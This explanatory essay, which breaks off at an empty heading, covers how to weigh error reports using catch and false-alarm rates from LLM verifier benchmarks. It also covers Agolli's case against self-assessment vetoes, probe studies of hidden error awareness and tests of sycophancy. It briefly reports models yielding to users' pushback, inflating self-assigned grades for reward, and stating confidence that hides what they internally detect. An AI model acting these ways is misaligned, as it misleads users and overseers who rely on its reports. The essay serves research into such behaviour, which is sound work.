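Some people ask "Are you sure?" after every answer. Their catch rate equals their false alarm rate, so f/c is 1 and the agent should stay at 90%. The same goes for anyone who challenges sound and unsound work equally often, however stern their tone.

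But a challenge without an argument can still be informative. Suppose a teacher asks "Are you sure?" after 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. A pupil who was 90% confident in an answer should drop to 69% on hearing the question. If the teacher then repeats the question whenever a pupil sticks to an answer, right or wrong, the repetition gives the pupil no further reason to doubt it.

Automated evaluators can be just as indiscriminate. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. Some of these programs rejected every submission for their task, good or bad, and they accounted for 87.9–96.0% of each model's false rejections. A rejection from such a program is no evidence that the work is wrong, but an average false alarm rate across many tasks wouldn't show which programs to ignore. One could identify them by submitting work known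 to be right.

### How often real evaluators are wrong

Researchers have recently measured how often many language models miss errors and how often they reject correct work when checking what people or other models have produced. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Each design had a correct version and a buggy one, and Mahmud confirmed by simulation which was which. The models saw one version at a time, with the specification, and couldn't run it. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct versions that models rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Models sometimes rejected correct versions because they misapplied Verilog's rules or relied on requirements that weren't in the specification.

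In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, most of them proofs. A solution counted as sound only if every step was correct and properly justified. GPT-5 caught 93.7% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the sound ones. The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were sound, so the 14.3% represents six solutions.

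*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested how well 12 models check medical physics calculations, such as how long to run a radiotherapy beam. Most models checked 150 correct calculations and 150 with a planted error, and two expensive models checked half as many. Each model checked its calculations once with a colleague's full worksheet and once with only the final result. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both formats, with a false alarm rate of no more than 4%. Several others raised many more false alarms when they saw only the result.

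The table applies the formula to some of these rates. The last column uses unrounded rates where possible and assumes that 90% of the work was sound beforehand, a figure chosen for illustration and not taken from the studies.

| Evaluator and task | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Chance the work is sound after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, olympiad solutions (Pandit and colleagues) | 93.7% | 14.3% | 58% |
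| GPT-4.1, olympiad solutions (Pandit and colleagues) | 20.3% | 2.4% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, circuits (Mahmud) | 96.5% | 1.8% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1, circuits (Mahmud) | 98.2% | 58.8% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b, full worksheets (Nusrat) | 82% | 5.3% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b, results only (Nusrat) | 96% | 38.7% | 78% |
| Mistral Large 3, results only (Nusrat) | 90% | 85% | 89% |

GPT-4.1 flagged hardly any sound olympiad solutions but most of the correct circuits. The two tasks differed in instructions as well as subject, but the contrast shows that it is risky to assume a model's false alarm rate on one task applies to another.

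On the olympiad solutions, a report of a flaw from GPT-4.1 should move the agent about as much as one from GPT-5, even though GPT-4.1 missed four in five of the flawed solutions. But its approval is much weaker evidence. If a solution starts with a 90% chance of being sound, GPT-5's approval raises that to about 99%, and GPT-4.1's only to 92%.

The 90% starting figure is far too high for that set of solutions. Only about a fifth were sound, so a report from GPT-5 leaves about a 4% chance that the solution is sound, instead of 58%. In a hospital, errors are rare, so a reported error is more likely to be a false alarm. Nusrat calculates that if 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms that the seven weaker models raised about bare results would point to a real error. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna or gpt-oss-120b wrongly rejected a result, the correction it offered was always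 wrong too, so a physicist who accepted it would have replaced a right number with a wrong one.

Catch rates may be lower than these in ordinary work. Nusrat planted the errors, and most were large. On 42 of the circuit designs, Mahmud compared real bugs from code-writing models with artificial ones, each made with a single small change. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

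Error rates also depend on the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that a model detected omitted steps 48 percentage points more often when the prompt listed types of error than when it made a general request to find errors, with no increase in false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that five models misjudged code more often when asked to explain their verdicts and propose fixes. But when Mahmud asked for reasons, some weaker models made far fewer false rejections. The difference may depend on whether the models reasoned before giving a verdict. Jin and Chen's most detailed prompt asked for the verdict first, and Mahmud found that telling models to trace the logic helped only if they did so before giving a verdict.

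Published "false-positive rates" don't always measure f. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent scientific papers. On the astrophysics papers, the best system caught 71% of the errors and the worst caught almost none. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, but these rates measure the share of a system's objections to the unaltered papers that were false. A reviewer that raises 20 objections per paper, 10% of them false, makes about two false objections per paper on average, so its false alarm rate per paper could be close to 100%.

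Human reviewers aren't necessarily better. Nusrat cites incident data from one institution, where physicists reviewing radiotherapy plans before treatment missed most of the errors they could have caught. Such data can show a low catch rate but are little help in measuring false alarms, because a needless query about a sound plan doesn't usually become an incident. Nusrat's own benchmark has no human scores yet.

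### What makes a recheck independent

The agent that gives its reasoning a 53% chance of being sound might recheck it with a method that passes 95% of sound reasoning and 30% of flawed reasoning. If the reasoning passes, the odds of 9 to 8 become 9 × 0.95 to 8 × 0.30, and the chance that it is sound rises to 78%. If it fails, the chance drops to about 7%. But if the recheck repeats whatever mistake the agent made the first time, it will pass flawed reasoning 95% of the time too. A pass may well reassure the agent then, but the chance stays at 53%.

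A recheck is useful only if it is less likely to pass flawed reasoning than sound reasoning. Redoing a sum on a calculator can catch an arithmetic mistake, but not a misread bill. For the same reason, the volunteer would need to ask a sober friend to check the reasoning.

Nusrat found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a necessary correction in all 20 of its attempts at a radiotherapy calculation. The correction accounts for the beam spreading out with distance. When the model checked a colleague's results, it accepted all 20 that lacked the correction and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones. For this calculation and this mistake, an error report from the model would be evidence that the colleague was right.

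Claude Opus 5.5 included the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results. Professional guidelines in radiotherapy recommend a second calculation with a separate algorithm and separate data. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, describes a similar risk with proofs, where a checker that accepts the same false lemma as the person proposing the proof won't notice the error.

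Asking a model again usually isn't an independent check. When Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, each gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the circuits, and a majority vote was no more accurate than a single answer. Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from majority votes among up to 16 quick answers from gpt-oss-20b, but letting the model reason for longer helped considerably.

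Agreement between different evaluators can mislead in the same way. If nine evaluators like the one in the illustration independently reported an error, the chance that the reasoning was sound would fall to about one in 15 million. But the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Two independent reports would leave a 12% chance that the reasoning was sound.

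The 78% figure also assumes that the recheck's pass rates are the same when the evaluator has reported a flaw as when it hasn't. That assumption can fail if, for example, the recheck and the evaluator both tend to reject valid but unusual proofs. The agent should then use pass rates from cases where the evaluator objected, if it has them.

### Sound reasoning and true conclusions

The agent may care more about whether its conclusion is true than about whether its reasoning was sound. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways a language model reached right answers through bad reasoning, including "Miracle Steps", where the answer appears without an intelligible derivation. Errors can also cancel out. Nusrat found that when GPT-6 Luna calibrated a radiation beam, it sometimes made two mistakes that offset each other closely enough for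 its answer to count as correct.

Suppose that sound reasoning always leads to a true conclusion and that flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time. If the reasoning is 53% likely to be sound, confidence in the conclusion should be 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.3, or 67%. It was 93% before the report and would be about 85% after a successful recheck. The 30% will be higher for a yes-or-no question and much lower for a sum with many possible answers. If sound reasoning leads to a true conclusion only 80% of the time, as a forecaster's might, the 67% becomes 56%.

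These figures assume that the evaluator reports flawed reasoning equally often whether the conclusion is true or false. An evaluator who sees only the answer can't meet that assumption, because a correct answer reached by luck looks the same as one reached by good reasoning. In that case, it is better to apply the formula directly to the conclusion, with c as the rate at which the evaluator reports flawed reasoning when the conclusion is false, and f as the rate when it is true. If the conclusion was 93% likely to be true before the report, and c and f are still 80% and 10%, it is 62% likely to be true afterward.

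### What the calculation leaves open

Wedgwood can recommend this calculation to imperfect thinkers while denying that it determines what is rational for them to believe. The calculation doesn't refute him, because it counts the agent's reasoning as one more item in a track record and leaves out how good this particular piece of reasoning is, which is what he thinks matters.

People who agree with Christensen can still disagree about the starting figure. The agent could count all its past sums, only short ones, or only those it did while feeling alert. Narrower groups are often more informative, as long as they contain enough cases. But if the agent counts only "correct deductions from these premises", s is 100% and no report can lower it. Christensen rules this out because the agent would have to rely on the disputed reasoning to place it in that group.

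The boundary isn't always clear. Christensen discusses an example from the philosopher Andrew Moon. Boris knows that Cho is reliable, and Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn, about whom Boris knows nothing else, then says that Peggy isn't there. Moon thinks Boris may use his disputed belief about Peggy to dismiss Quinn, and proposes exceptions to Independence for such cases. Christensen agrees that Boris may dismiss Quinn, but thinks no exception is needed. Boris can reason that people are usually right when they believe a source they know to be reliable over an unknown source that the first has given them grounds to distrust. This reasoning relies on the kind of evidence Boris has and doesn't assume that Peggy is at the party.

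Often the agent doesn't know the evaluator's error rates. Suppose it thinks false alarm rates of 10% and 40% are equally likely, and the other figures stay the same. It should average the two rates before using the formula, which gives about 64%. Averaging the two results, 82% and 53%, would give a higher answer, because it ignores that a report on work that is usually sound is itself some evidence that the evaluator objects too often.

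Even careful measurement can leave wide uncertainty about how many alarms are real. If 1% of calculations were wrong, the estimated share of real alarms would range from 20% to 100% across the five best checkers in Nusrat's study, but the cautious lower bounds are only 10% to 28%. Few people have recorded how often a colleague, let alone a stranger, objects to sound work. Without such a record, the agent can at least ask how likely this person would have been to raise the same objection if the reasoning had been sound.

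## Keeping a conclusion while having it checked

An agent that has worked out how likely an error report is to be right still has to decide what to do about it. Take a security analyst who is 95% sure that attackers can exploit a function in a piece of software. A reviewer doubts the analysis without saying why, and given the reviewer's record, 85% would be more reasonable. The analyst could do any of the following:

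- withdraw the conclusion, and stop relying on it in further work
- lower their confidence to 85%, but go on relying on it
- qualify it when reporting it, for example by mentioning the reviewer's doubts
- check it, perhaps by attacking a test copy of the software
- delay anything that depends on it, such as switching off a service that customers use

Lowering confidence in a conclusion and checking it need different reasons. At 85% confidence, the analyst can still use the conclusion to decide which file to read next, so they needn't withdraw it. But 85% may not be enough to justify switching off the service if an hour's test would show whether that is necessary. Even an analyst who rightly stayed at 95% might think the test worth running first. Someone can also have good reason to lower their confidence but no reason to check, because little depends on the answer. Delaying action to run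 a check makes sense only if the delay would do less harm than the mistake it might prevent.

Whether someone has a reason to check a conclusion depends partly on how confident they still are in it. Someone who is certain of a conclusion expects any check to confirm it, so a check seems pointless to them unless it would reassure somebody else. A volunteer who stays certain that Ferdinand is not a bull will find it hard to explain why they want a sober friend to look at the puzzle.

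### The software vulnerability

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) uses these distinctions to argue against a natural rule for AI agents that correct themselves. In the main example, an agent examines the source code of a widely used software library. It traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and soundly concludes that an attacker could run commands that the function should block.

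Before the agent files its report, an evaluator reviews the investigation. This evaluator has caught many mistakes that other agents missed. It finds no specific error here, but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. Its warnings of this kind also have an excellent record. This one is mistaken, but the agent can't know that. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning with good reason. Yet the agent still believes that the function is exploitable, so it is akratic.

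Agolli opposes the rule that an agent should give up any belief it judges unjustified when assessing itself. Developers could build this rule into a system as what he calls a veto. Akrasia here means holding a belief while judging it unjustified. Agolli points out that a ban on akrasia doesn't support the veto, because an agent could also comply by giving up the judgement, as Titelbaum recommends.

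A better argument for the veto is practical. An agent that can't tell which warnings are misleading must either keep every conclusion it is warned about or give them all up. If most warnings are right, giving them all up is better. This argument relies on something like Lasonen-Aarnio's claim that people can't feasibly train themselves to ignore only the misleading warnings.

Agolli thinks AI agents might be different. The process that decides whether an agent keeps a conclusion might respond to an internal signal that the agent's reasoning was sound. The agent's self-assessment might have no access to this signal, and no record of how often the conclusions the agent keeps turn out to be sound. Agolli calls such an agent "dissociated".

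### A thousand warnings

To test whether a dissociated agent should obey the veto, Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions, each followed by a warning from an evaluator whose warnings are right nine times in ten. So 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded (they came from defective reasoning) and 100 are well-founded. Agolli supposes that the well-founded conclusions are true and the ill-founded ones false. The agent gains one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores nothing for giving one up. The signal appears in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones.

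| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

An agent without the signal can use only the first two policies, and in that case the argument for the veto is correct. The third policy is best for an agent that has the signal.

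How good does the signal have to be? Let π be the share of well-founded conclusions among those that draw a warning, v the gain from keeping a well-founded one, and w the loss from keeping an ill-founded one. Let a and b be how often the signal is present in well-founded and ill-founded cases. Following the signal then gains πav per case on average and loses (1 − π)bw. It beats giving everything up if πav is greater than (1 − π)bw, or equivalently if

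a/b > (1 − π)w / (πv)

With Agolli's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the signal's ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The warning leaves the odds that the conclusion is well-founded at 1 to 9, and the signal raises them to 19 to 9, a 68% chance.

The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the evaluator's warnings were right 95% of the time, the threshold would rise to 19, and following the signal would score zero, the same as giving everything up. If the warnings were right 90% of the time but keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost two points, the score would fall from 50 to 5. With a three-point loss, the score would be −40, and the agent should give up every conclusion.

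### How a reliable self-assessment can be wrong when it matters

If the self-assessment were based only on the evaluator's record, it would reject all 1,000 conclusions. Agolli next gives it information the process that keeps conclusions doesn't use, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step.

| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
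|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment can use only the check's result. It approves the 60 conclusions with a favourable result, because 40 of them are well-founded, and rejects the other 940, because only 60 of them are. It is right about 40 well-founded conclusions and 880 ill-founded ones, or 920 of the 1,000.

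But a veto makes a difference only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In 57 of the 101 such cases, the conclusion is well-founded, so the self-assessment is wrong more often than right. The veto would remove 44 bad conclusions and 57 good ones, lowering the score from 50 to 37.

The figure of 920 makes the self-assessment look better than it is. Rejecting every conclusion would be right 900 times, and following the signal alone would be right 950 times. Overruling the more accurate judgment is likely to do harm. A self-assessment that was more accurate than the signal overall would be right in most of their disagreements, though it could still be wrong in most of those where it rejects a conclusion the agent keeps. The harm done by the veto also depends on the equal weights. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm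 as keeping a well-founded one does good, the agent does better to give up all 101.

### Why the disputed conclusions are worth checking

The self-assessment's objections are still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected in the self-assessment are ill-founded, compared with one of the 39 approved.

Agolli supposes that the agent first uses a conclusion in its own reasoning and later reports it to others, and he scores these two uses separately. An unchecked report gains one point if the conclusion is well-founded and loses one if it isn't. A check subtracts 0.2 points, always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and stops ill-founded reports from going out.

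Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44, or 13, while checking them first scores 57 − 20.2, or 36.8. Reporting the 39 approved conclusions unchecked scores 37, and checking them first would reduce this to 30.2. In general, a conclusion that the agent would otherwise report is worth checking if the chance that it is ill-founded is greater than the number of points deducted for the check. The agent therefore scores highest, 123.8 in total, by keeping all 140 conclusions and checking only the 101 disputed ones before reporting them.

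Most of that advantage comes from checking. An agent that kept all 140 and reported them unchecked would score 100. One that stopped using the 101 in its own reasoning, but still had them checked before reporting, would score 110.8. So withdrawing the disputed conclusions until somebody checks them loses 13 points, about half as many as not checking them at all. An imperfect check also helps. With the recheck described earlier, which passes 95% of sound reasoning and 30% of flawed reasoning, the agent would score about 21 on the disputed reports, compared with 13 with no check.

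### Comparative Authority

Agolli proposes replacing the veto with a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Designers should let the self-assessment force withdrawal only if they have evidence that this makes the agent better at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The system must also let reliable information that already guides the agent's decisions correct the self-assessment, without making the self-assessment merely repeat those decisions.

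A conflict between the agent's conclusion and its self-assessment should lead to an investigation that can inspect the disputed step, not just rerun the original method. Designers should try to give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to a record of how often the agent was right to keep a conclusion. The self-assessment should also keep its own checks. Until the investigation is finished, the self-assessment's objection can limit what the agent says and does, even if the agent is right to keep the conclusion. For example, the agent might mark the vulnerability as contested, ask for verification, or postpone anything irreversible.

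Agolli doesn't recommend akrasia as a permanent condition. If the agent could use the signal in its self-assessment, it would learn that 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions (56%) are well-founded. The self-assessment would then no longer count against the disputed conclusions, and the conflict would disappear without the agent withdrawing anything.

The principle is more useful to designers than to the agent. Based on its self-assessment, the agent estimates that each disputed conclusion has only a 6% chance of being well-founded, so it wouldn't consider even a check that deducts 0.2 points worthwhile. Someone who has compared the agent's past decisions with the facts has to arrange in advance for a checker to review those conclusions.

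### Why agreement is a poor target

Instead of installing a veto, developers could reward a system in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that the system could earn this reward by getting worse. He describes an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else in the records supports the conclusion. The agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway.

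The auditor and the agent that found the vulnerability each have a conclusion that conflicts with their self-assessment. The auditor should withdraw its conclusion, while the other agent needs a better-informed self-assessment. If training rewarded agreement between the two, the auditor could earn the same reward by learning to approve its mistake.

Agolli also shows that statistics about the conflict aren't enough to determine which repair is needed. He describes two populations of 1,000 cases, each with 100 well-founded conclusions. In both, the agent keeps 140 conclusions, and the self-assessment rejects all 1,000. Someone who saw only the warnings, the agent's decisions and the self-assessments couldn't tell the populations apart. But the 140 include 95 well-founded conclusions in the first population and only 45 in the second. A veto would lower the score from 50 to 0 in the first and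 raise it from −50 to 0 in the second. If the self-assessment instead approved whatever the agent kept, its number of correct verdicts would rise from 900 to 950 in the first and fall to 850 in the second.

More conflict can be a sign of progress. If the auditor had previously missed the problem with the identifiers during self-assessment, learning to spot it would create a new disagreement.

Agolli cites no study that trains a model to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree. He relies on related results, such as Africa and Ting's finding that when a model's own grades determine its rewards, the grades rise without a matching rise in accuracy. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tests another kind of enforced agreement, between a model's written reasoning and its answer. Under adversarial pressure, models sometimes gave answers that their reasoning didn't support. Regenerating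 the answers to match the reasoning did more harm than good on both sets of multiple-choice questions. One difficulty was that reasoning written under sustained pressure contained both the correct option and the attacker's.

### Is the signal just more evidence?

Philosophers who think that error reports can defeat a belief have a good reply to Agolli, which is that the signal is more higher-order evidence. An agent with only the warning should doubt its conclusion, but one that also has the signal has evidence on both sides. If the signal is strong enough, the belief was justified all along, and the agent's negative self-assessment was mistaken because it left out some of the agent's evidence.

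Agolli accepts that this may be the right description of some agents. For example, an agent might learn to check particular steps and enter a state that represents whether they succeeded. He sees reason to count that state among the agent's grounds, as long as the check's reliability doesn't depend on the disputed conclusion. A defeat theorist can then criticise the self-assessment and also reject the veto. If the signal is instead a reliable mechanism whose output the agent doesn't possess as evidence, Agolli says the veto still makes the agent do worse, even if philosophers disagree about whether keeping the conclusion is rational.

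The reply brings Agolli much closer to Christensen than the word "keep" suggests. In the 101 disputed cases, Christensen's method would give someone who knew about the signal a credence of 56%, because Agolli stipulates that the well-founded conclusions are the true ones. An agent that had been 95% confident would have to become much less confident. Agolli notes that 56% need not justify outright belief.

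The argument also doesn't support Wedgwood's verdict on the immune volunteer. That verdict doesn't depend on any signal that distinguishes immune people from susceptible ones, and Agolli's calculation favours keeping conclusions only when there is such a signal and it exceeds the threshold.

### What models' internal states contain

Whether any AI system is like Agolli's agent is an empirical question. He distinguishes between information a model contains, information it uses to decide whether to keep a conclusion, and information available to its self-assessment. His example requires a signal that the model uses in that decision but that isn't available to its self-assessment.

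There is good evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal activity of four language models whether their answers were right. They compared this with asking the model whether its answer was true. Each method's score is how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one model on trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85 and asking scored at most 0.74. On mathematics, the same model's scores were 0.92 and 0.60.

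Orgad and colleagues also had a probe choose among 30 answers that a model had given to the same question. On some types of question, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, so the model often contained information that favoured a right answer it rarely gave. But when probes trained on one kind of task were tested on another, they rarely did better than simple measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

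Later studies have found similar gaps. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across 19 image conditions, including one in which it was right only 22% of the time. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues report that a probe on a small model's mathematical reasoning scored 0.95 at detecting wrong answers, while stated confidence scored 0.67.

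Some of this information may also be available in the written reasoning, though. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared probes with a classifier that used only 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often it backtracked. The probes scored 0.81 on both models tested, and the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text. A model assessing its own reasoning can read the text too, so better training alone might close part of the gap.

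It is less clear which of these signals models use. Agolli cites earlier work by Dharshan Kumaran and others in which a model's confidence predicted whether it changed its answer after contrary advice. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using or altering the signal they had found, and none meaningfully improved the models' accuracy. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but they didn't test whether it affects a model's choice to keep a challenged answer.

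The best causal evidence points away from dissociation. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to judge its own trivia answers. It endorsed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. A probe on its internal activity just after each answer predicted which wrong answers it would reject with a score of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward measures, including stated confidence. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activity just after the answer brought back the model's ability to detect errors.

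So the model's yes-or-no self-assessment does reflect this signal, even though its stated confidence reflects only part of it. The model was also usually right when it rejected one of its first answers. About three-quarters of all its first answers were correct, which implies that only about one in six of the rejected ones was. Deferring to the self-assessment looks sensible for these questions, but they were factual questions with no written reasoning, and no evaluator had issued a warning.

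### Sound reasoning and right answers

Agolli also acknowledges that nearly all these studies measure whether a model's answer is correct, while he needs a signal of whether its reasoning was sound. He says no study has yet measured such a signal. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) classified the reasoning behind 50–69% of three small models' correct answers as flawed. A signal of correctness would favour keeping all of those answers.

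*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether a model has the internal signal that Agolli's example needs, one that is right when the model's self-assessment is wrong. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the reasoning in a solution was valid, using cases that the model had judged correctly. The probe's accuracy fell below 50% on solutions that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning and that the model had wrongly judged valid. Even a probe trained on some of those solutions did poorly on them. The internal signal therefore failed in the same cases as the model's own verdict.

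A signal of sound reasoning may also partly reflect how believable the conclusion is. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi gave models short logical arguments. Without step-by-step reasoning, one model recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. The researchers found that the model represents validity and plausibility in similar ways, and that adding its internal pattern for plausibility could change its judgment of validity. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias in its answers.

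A result from Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) is more encouraging for Agolli. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, they planted a wrong result in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. Their probes detected it with scores above 0.98, but predicted no better than chance whether it would make the final answer wrong. So a signal can indicate a flaw in the working without simply tracking whether the answer is wrong. But the researchers planted the flaw themselves, and they don't claim the models used the signal.

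Existing probes also seem far from Agolli's threshold. Subhnil and colleagues examined wrong solutions that were recoverable until a single step ruined them. With a cutoff of 0.5, their probe for the larger model rated 81% of these solutions as probably correct. Even if it rated every sound solution that way, the rating would be only about 1.2 times as common among sound solutions as among these flawed ones, and Agolli's example requires a ratio above 9. A stricter cutoff might do better, and the probe was trained to predict correct answers rather than sound reasoning.

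### The experiments Agolli proposes

Agolli's first experiment would measure the signal directly. Researchers would need investigations they already know to be sound or unsound, including true conclusions from defective reasoning and false conclusions from sound reasoning about misleading inputs. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) shows one way to produce the first kind by prompting a model to give a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation. The researchers would add warnings and independently vary whether each was right, how reliable its source had been, and how assertive it sounded. Among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, they would then compare how often the signal appears in sound and defective reasoning. In the worked example, the ratio of these two rates has to exceed 880/60, or about 14.7. They would have to test any trained probe on datasets it wasn't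 trained on.

A second experiment would test whether the model uses the signal and whether its self-assessment lacks access to it. If researchers changed the signal while holding the warning fixed, a dissociated agent would change which conclusions it kept but not how it assessed them. If they changed the evaluator's record while the signal stayed strong, the agent would change its assessments but keep the same conclusions. This pattern would also be evidence that the agent has two conflicting attitudes rather than just giving inconsistent answers to different prompts. Agolli thinks his advice to designers holds either way.

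The third experiment would compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that has access to the signal but keeps its own checks. Agolli predicts that with the veto, the agent will keep a smaller share of its well-founded conclusions after misleading warnings. That is almost guaranteed, since a rule that withdraws more conclusions will usually withdraw some good ones. Researchers should therefore also count the bad ones it removes. His riskier prediction is that giving the self-assessment access to the signal will reduce conflict without making the agent worse at deciding what to keep.

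Finally, researchers would need to find out whether training had changed the model's self-assessment or only its reports. A model might learn to report approval of a conclusion but still be able to locate the error when asked in a different way.

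## Testing whether a language model yields to reasons or to pressure

Users often tell a language model that its answer is wrong without saying why. If the model then changes its answer, it may be reasonably considering the chance that the user has noticed a mistake, or it may just be going along with the user.

Researchers call this habit of going along with users sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, define it as a tendency to give responses that match what the user believes, often at the expense of the truth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a definition that is easier to test. On factual questions, a sycophantic model moves towards the user's belief by more than the evidence in the user's message justifies. (The word also covers flattery and excessive validation, which need other tests.)

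A conciliating agent changes its confidence only as much as the challenge warrants. In the earlier example, the teacher's "Are you sure?" lowered the pupil's confidence from 90% to 69%, but the pupil's answer was still the most likely one. A conciliating model in the pupil's position would give the same answer and express more doubt, whether the challenge came from the user or from a colleague of the user with the same track record. A sycophantic model yields because the user disagrees, so it might drop the answer even if the user challenges every answer.

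### Why one changed answer is not enough

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly, the user says "I don't think so", and the model switches. If the model was only 55% confident and the user is usually right, switching was reasonable, even though the new answer is wrong. If the model was almost certain, it probably yielded to pressure, even though the conversation could be word for word the same.

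A change from a wrong answer to a right one is just as ambiguous, because on yes-or-no questions a model that reverses itself whenever anyone objects will correct every wrong answer that someone challenges.

Some tests add together changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, challenges answers to medical and mathematical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with an invented citation. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes both kinds of change. Batista and Griffiths report an overall rate of 58.2%, with changes from right to wrong in 14.7% of cases. So about three-quarters of the changes SycEval counted as sycophancy were from wrong to right.

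### Counting four outcomes

A better test starts with questions whose answers the researchers know. They record the model's first answer, then continue the conversation in two versions, one where the user challenges the answer without giving a reason and one where the user supplies real evidence, such as a passage from a reliable source. They then count how many right answers the model kept or dropped, and how many wrong answers it corrected or kept.

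*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) names two of the possible results. Unsupported yielding is dropping a right answer after pushback with no new information. Rational updating is correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

The table uses invented numbers for two models that each answer 200 questions, getting 140 right and 60 wrong at first.

| Model and message | Right, kept | Right, dropped | Wrong, corrected | Still wrong | Right at the end |
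|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, bare challenge | 126 | 14 | 3 | 57 | 129 |
| Model B, bare challenge | 126 | 14 | 30 | 30 | 156 |
| Model A, evidence | 138 | 2 | 12 | 48 | 150 |
| Model B, evidence | 138 | 2 | 51 | 9 | 189 |

Both models drop 10% of their right answers after a bare challenge, so counting only those would show no difference between them. But the same challenge lowers Model A's accuracy from 70% to 64.5% and raises Model B's to 78%. Model A also corrects only a fifth of its mistakes when given good evidence, so it responds too little to evidence as well as giving way too easily to pressure.

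Even an uninformative challenge can help by prompting a model to recheck its answer, which may turn up a reason to change it. If each question has four options, blind switching can't explain all of Model B's corrections, because replacing every challenged answer with a random alternative would correct only about a third of the mistakes.

The version with evidence also needs a control. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which a language model invents convincing support for a wrong answer when the tested model's first answer was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong. A model that accepts anything that looks like a citation will correct many mistakes in this test. Its corrections are impressive only if it also resists equally convincing support for wrong answers.

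### How far confidence moves

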